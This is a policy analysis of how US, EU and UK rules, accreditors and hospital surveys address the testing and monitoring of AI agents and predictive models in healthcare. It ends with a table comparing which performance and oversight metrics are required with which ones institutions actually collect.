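Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA as apparently willing to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The trade protects patients only if the monitoring happens and someone can withdraw the product quickly. Either way, the first hospitals to use the product would bear more of the uncertainty.

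RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is considering what the agency calls a "competency-based approach" to testing devices before sale, inspired by how human clinicians are "evaluated and credentialed". Benchmarks would correspond to clinicians' examinations, and trials on real or simulated patients to their supervised practice.

Formal policy may take years. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's priorities for the 2027 financial year include drafting guidance on generative AI and finalising guidance on the life cycle of AI devices, which has been in draft since January 2025. Covington notes that the FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through decisions on individual products, so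 the conditions it attaches to the first authorised agents may show what monitoring it expects before any guidance does.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The main disagreements are about who should be responsible, how to classify products and how prescriptive the rules should be.

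*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is persuasive for some metrics, because a vendor with a hundred customers can detect a rare error that no single clinic would see often enough to recognise. But only the hospital can measure whether its tired reviewers catch an agent's mistakes, or whether it still runs an agent whose owner has left, even if the vendor pays for the work.

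In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the FDA's two axes for assessing risk but opposes using a product's position on them to determine its legal class or route to market. It also warns that abrupt category lines would encourage manufacturers to design around them. For example, a company could add a "confirm" button that clinicians press without reading, so that its agent counts as supervised. This is Goodhart's law applied to a category instead of a number, and a requirement to report catch rates would help expose it.

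The Chamber would also replace broad claims of "competency" with tests of specific tasks, including whether a device escalates when it should. It wants regulators to consider both unnecessary referrals and missed ones.

In an earlier consultation, the device companies' trade group, AdvaMed, opposed uniform monitoring rules, arguing that existing quality rules were sufficient and that no single approach suits every device, according to MedTech Dive. A uniform error limit would make little sense for both a scheduling agent and one that adjusts insulin. But the objection is weaker against requiring each company to publish the limit it has chosen and how often its product exceeds it. The AMA has also called for risk-based oversight, which leaves open who would set the limits.

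### Certification of health records software

US certification rules apply to companies that sell EHR software, not directly to the hospitals that use it. Since January 2025, certified products have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive model the EHR company supplies. These include how the model was tested, how it performed, whether its fairness was assessed and how often the developer plans to update it.

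The rule requires disclosure but sets no minimum for accuracy or fairness. In December 2025 ASTP, the federal office that runs certification, proposed removing these AI requirements as part of a much larger cut to the programme. Even with them, certification does not require anyone to measure how an agent performs in a particular hospital.

Hospitals have not pressed for stricter rules. The AHA, replying to a separate federal request for ideas on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care, praised the administration for recognising that excessive regulation can raise costs and reduce access to care.

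### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its main duties on high-risk systems. In healthcare, high-risk systems include AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. An agent that treats patients would probably qualify as such a device, but one that only books routine appointments probably would not.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

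Once the Act's rules apply, developers will have to design each system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act names automation bias as a risk overseers should remain aware of, but sets no catch rate, review time or maximum workload. Awareness is a low standard, since flawed advice still misled the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

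The Act requires systems to record events automatically, and both developers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is long enough to investigate an incident like the Medicare one, but not a fault that someone notices after a year.

Developers must also state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This comes closer than most rules to requiring a performance figure, but the developer chooses the metric and the Act sets no general minimum score. A developer could report how often an agent completes its tasks and omit the lower rate at which it completes them while following policy.

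Developers will need a plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after sale. Yang and colleagues see unresolved questions about what counts as a material change, how to monitor systems that update continuously and who is responsible for monitoring them. They also find that existing frameworks rarely include operational standards for reporting how well AI works for different groups of patients.

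EU medical device law already goes further by requiring manufacturers to report any statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents. Manufacturers must also choose in advance how they will detect such a rise, which is close to requiring a control chart. The requirement covers only products that qualify as devices, and it depends on hospitals telling manufacturers about incidents. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within ten days if a patient has died.

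### Medical device and NHS rules in the UK

In Great Britain, stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025. They include deadlines similar to the EU's for reporting serious incidents. As in the EU, manufacturers are responsible, and no general limit applies to an AI system's error rate. UK and US regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

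Two NHS safety standards cover health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use their products. A hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case before it puts a system into use. It must also decide which risks it will accept, usually by scoring the likelihood and severity of each hazard.

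These standards therefore require hospitals to produce numbers, but the numbers can be estimates. A safety officer could score a wrong levothyroxine order as "unlikely" without knowing the agent's error rate. If hospitals had to support each score with a measured rate and its upper limit, the standards would require much of the evidence in the refill agent's safety case.

### Guidance from the Joint Commission

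The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, so its standards influence them even where no law applies. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and CHAI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance recommends formal governance, local checks of performance and bias, continued monitoring in proportion to risk, confidential reporting of safety events, and staff training.

It is voluntary and separate from the accreditation standards, and it sets no number for any of these activities. A hospital could claim to monitor its refill agent whether it reviewed the agent's orders once a year or reviewed 200 of them a week. An accreditor could close much of this gap without choosing a universal limit. Its inspectors could ask each hospital for its list of agents, the limit it has set for each metric, the latest result and the name of the person who acts when a limit is breached.

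### How many hospitals test their AI

The best evidence on practice comes from the AHA's annual survey of hospitals' information technology. For the 2025 round, the organisers wrote to the chief executives of 6,175 hospitals between April and October and asked for a reply from the person who knew most about health IT. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2,351 non-federal acute care hospitals replied, a response rate of 55%. That rate must refer to acute care hospitals alone, because 2,351 is 38% of 6,175. The analysis covered 2,203 of these hospitals and found that generative AI had become more common than predictive AI.

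The published figures on testing are older and concern predictive AI. MedTech Dive reports that in the 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals (1,696) used predictive models connected to their EHR, and 61% of those had evaluated the models' accuracy with their own data. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly higher figure for use in 2023, 66%, and shows a rise to 71% in 2024.

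For 2024, the ASTP results on testing reported by Healthcare Dive are higher than those in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. That paper counts a hospital as testing for accuracy or bias only if it tested all or most of its models.

| Check on predictive AI, 2024 | ASTP's count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 74% | 56.9% |
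| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58.1% |

The difference probably arises because ASTP counts hospitals that checked only some of their models. It is largest for monitoring, where about one hospital in five appears to monitor only a few of its models. If the 58.1% refers to hospitals that use predictive AI, only about 41% of all hospitals both use it and monitor most of their models.

Testing is becoming more common. On the stricter count, 62.6% of hospitals checked accuracy in 2023 and 45% checked for bias. A year later, those shares had risen by eight points and about 12 points, respectively.

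Hospitals reported all these figures themselves. Weighting can correct for known differences between hospitals that replied and those that did not, such as size, but not for the possibility that hospitals with better governance were more willing to answer. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that respondents estimated what proportion of their predictive AI had been evaluated locally. These estimates do not show what the evaluations found, whether the hospital had set a limit, or whether anyone acted on the results.

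Other authors have drawn conclusions that the survey does not support. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* repeats the 58.1% figure and adds that most of these hospitals lacked continuous drift detection, which the survey questions described above would not show. It also calls 47.4% of hospitals a "majority".

The same review describes a voice-based system that completed 94% of its questions about patients' daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatment. A hospital that monitored only the questions about daily activities would have thought the system worked well.

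No comparable national figures appear to exist for agents. Hospitals probably test agents less than they test predictive models, because agents are harder to test. Hospitals can compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient, but someone has to judge whether an agent's order was right and whether the agent broke a rule in the process.

### Large and small hospitals

Smaller and more remote hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI in 2024. Half of critical access hospitals (small hospitals, usually at least 35 miles from another hospital) used it, compared with 80% of other hospitals. Similarly, 56% of rural hospitals used it, compared with 81% of urban ones.

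Belonging to a health system seems to matter more than size in whether a hospital uses machine learning. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that, after adjusting for other characteristics, large hospitals were about 15 percentage points more likely than small ones to use machine learning in their EHR. Hospitals in a health system were 27 points more likely than independent ones, and customers of the leading EHR companies were 21 points more likely than other hospitals.

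These differences concern how hospitals use models. On testing, the *Health Affairs* study behind the 2023 figures found that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or built models themselves. This fits the earlier argument that the cost of checking is hardest for small hospitals to bear. The hospitals least able to check an agent may therefore be those that depend most on a vendor's assurances.

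Rural hospitals may soon have more agents to check. Bettelheim reports that states are spending federal rural health money on AI, and that some, including Utah and Missouri, are also attending to risk management and security training.

### A vendor's survey of agents

A 2026 survey for Imprivata covered 250 officials responsible for security or AI strategy at health organisations. Imprivata is a digital security company that stands to gain if hospitals worry about agents' access. According to Bettelheim, 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey also found that 88% of respondents expected agents to do clinical and administrative work with at least some autonomy.

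In the same survey, 72% reported that AI tools or agents had gone into use without formal IT approval. This figure equals the sum of the 28% and the 44% only by coincidence, since it measures something different. Because it covers "AI tools or agents", a respondent could have answered yes because a nurse used an unapproved chatbot. The result shows that approval procedures often fail, but not how many hospitals have unapproved agents.

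Even for a random sample of 250, the 95% confidence interval for the 28% would run from about 23% to 34%. If respondents were already interested in AI security, the true share could be further from 28%. An independent survey could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking hospitals how many agents they run, how many have a named owner, and when they last searched for unlisted agents.

Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, suggests giving each agent credentials that work only for a particular task and a limited time. This would reduce the harm from forgotten agents whether or not the survey's percentages are accurate.

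### Required and collected metrics

The table compares the families of metrics with the rules and with evidence from practice. "Gap" means none of the rules discussed here requires that kind of metric, and "evidence missing" means no representative survey appears to show whether institutions collect it.

| Family of metrics | Does a rule require it? | Do institutions collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level of each task | **Gap.** The FDA's two axes are only a proposal | **Evidence missing** |
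| Task success and accuracy | Partly. The EU will require developers to state accuracy from 2027–28, and Utah sets agreement rates for Legion | Partly. 70.7% of US hospitals with predictive AI test most models; **evidence missing** for agents |
| Rule-following, such as policy-compliant completion | **Gap** | **Evidence missing** |
| Human review, such as catch rate and review time | **Gap.** The EU will require competent overseers but no rate | **Evidence missing** outside experiments |
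| Control over agents, such as owners, revocation and drift | **Gap** for rates. HIPAA requires user identifiers, logs and regular review | **Evidence missing.** Vendor-funded surveys suggest that many agents are unlisted or unapproved |
| Monitoring of error rates in use | Partly. EU device makers must report significant rises in incidents | Partly. 58.1% of US hospitals monitor predictive AI; **evidence missing** for agents |
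| Time to detection | **Gap.** Reporting deadlines mostly start at discovery | **Evidence missing** |
| Research use, such as out-of-purpose queries and unreported analyses | **Gap** for rates. NIH requires notice of a breach within 24 hours | **Evidence missing.** NIH counts confirmed violations but not agents' queries |
| Limits for expanding or withdrawing authority | Partly. NHS hospitals must define acceptable risk, and Utah sets review stages | **Evidence missing** beyond pilots such as Utah's |
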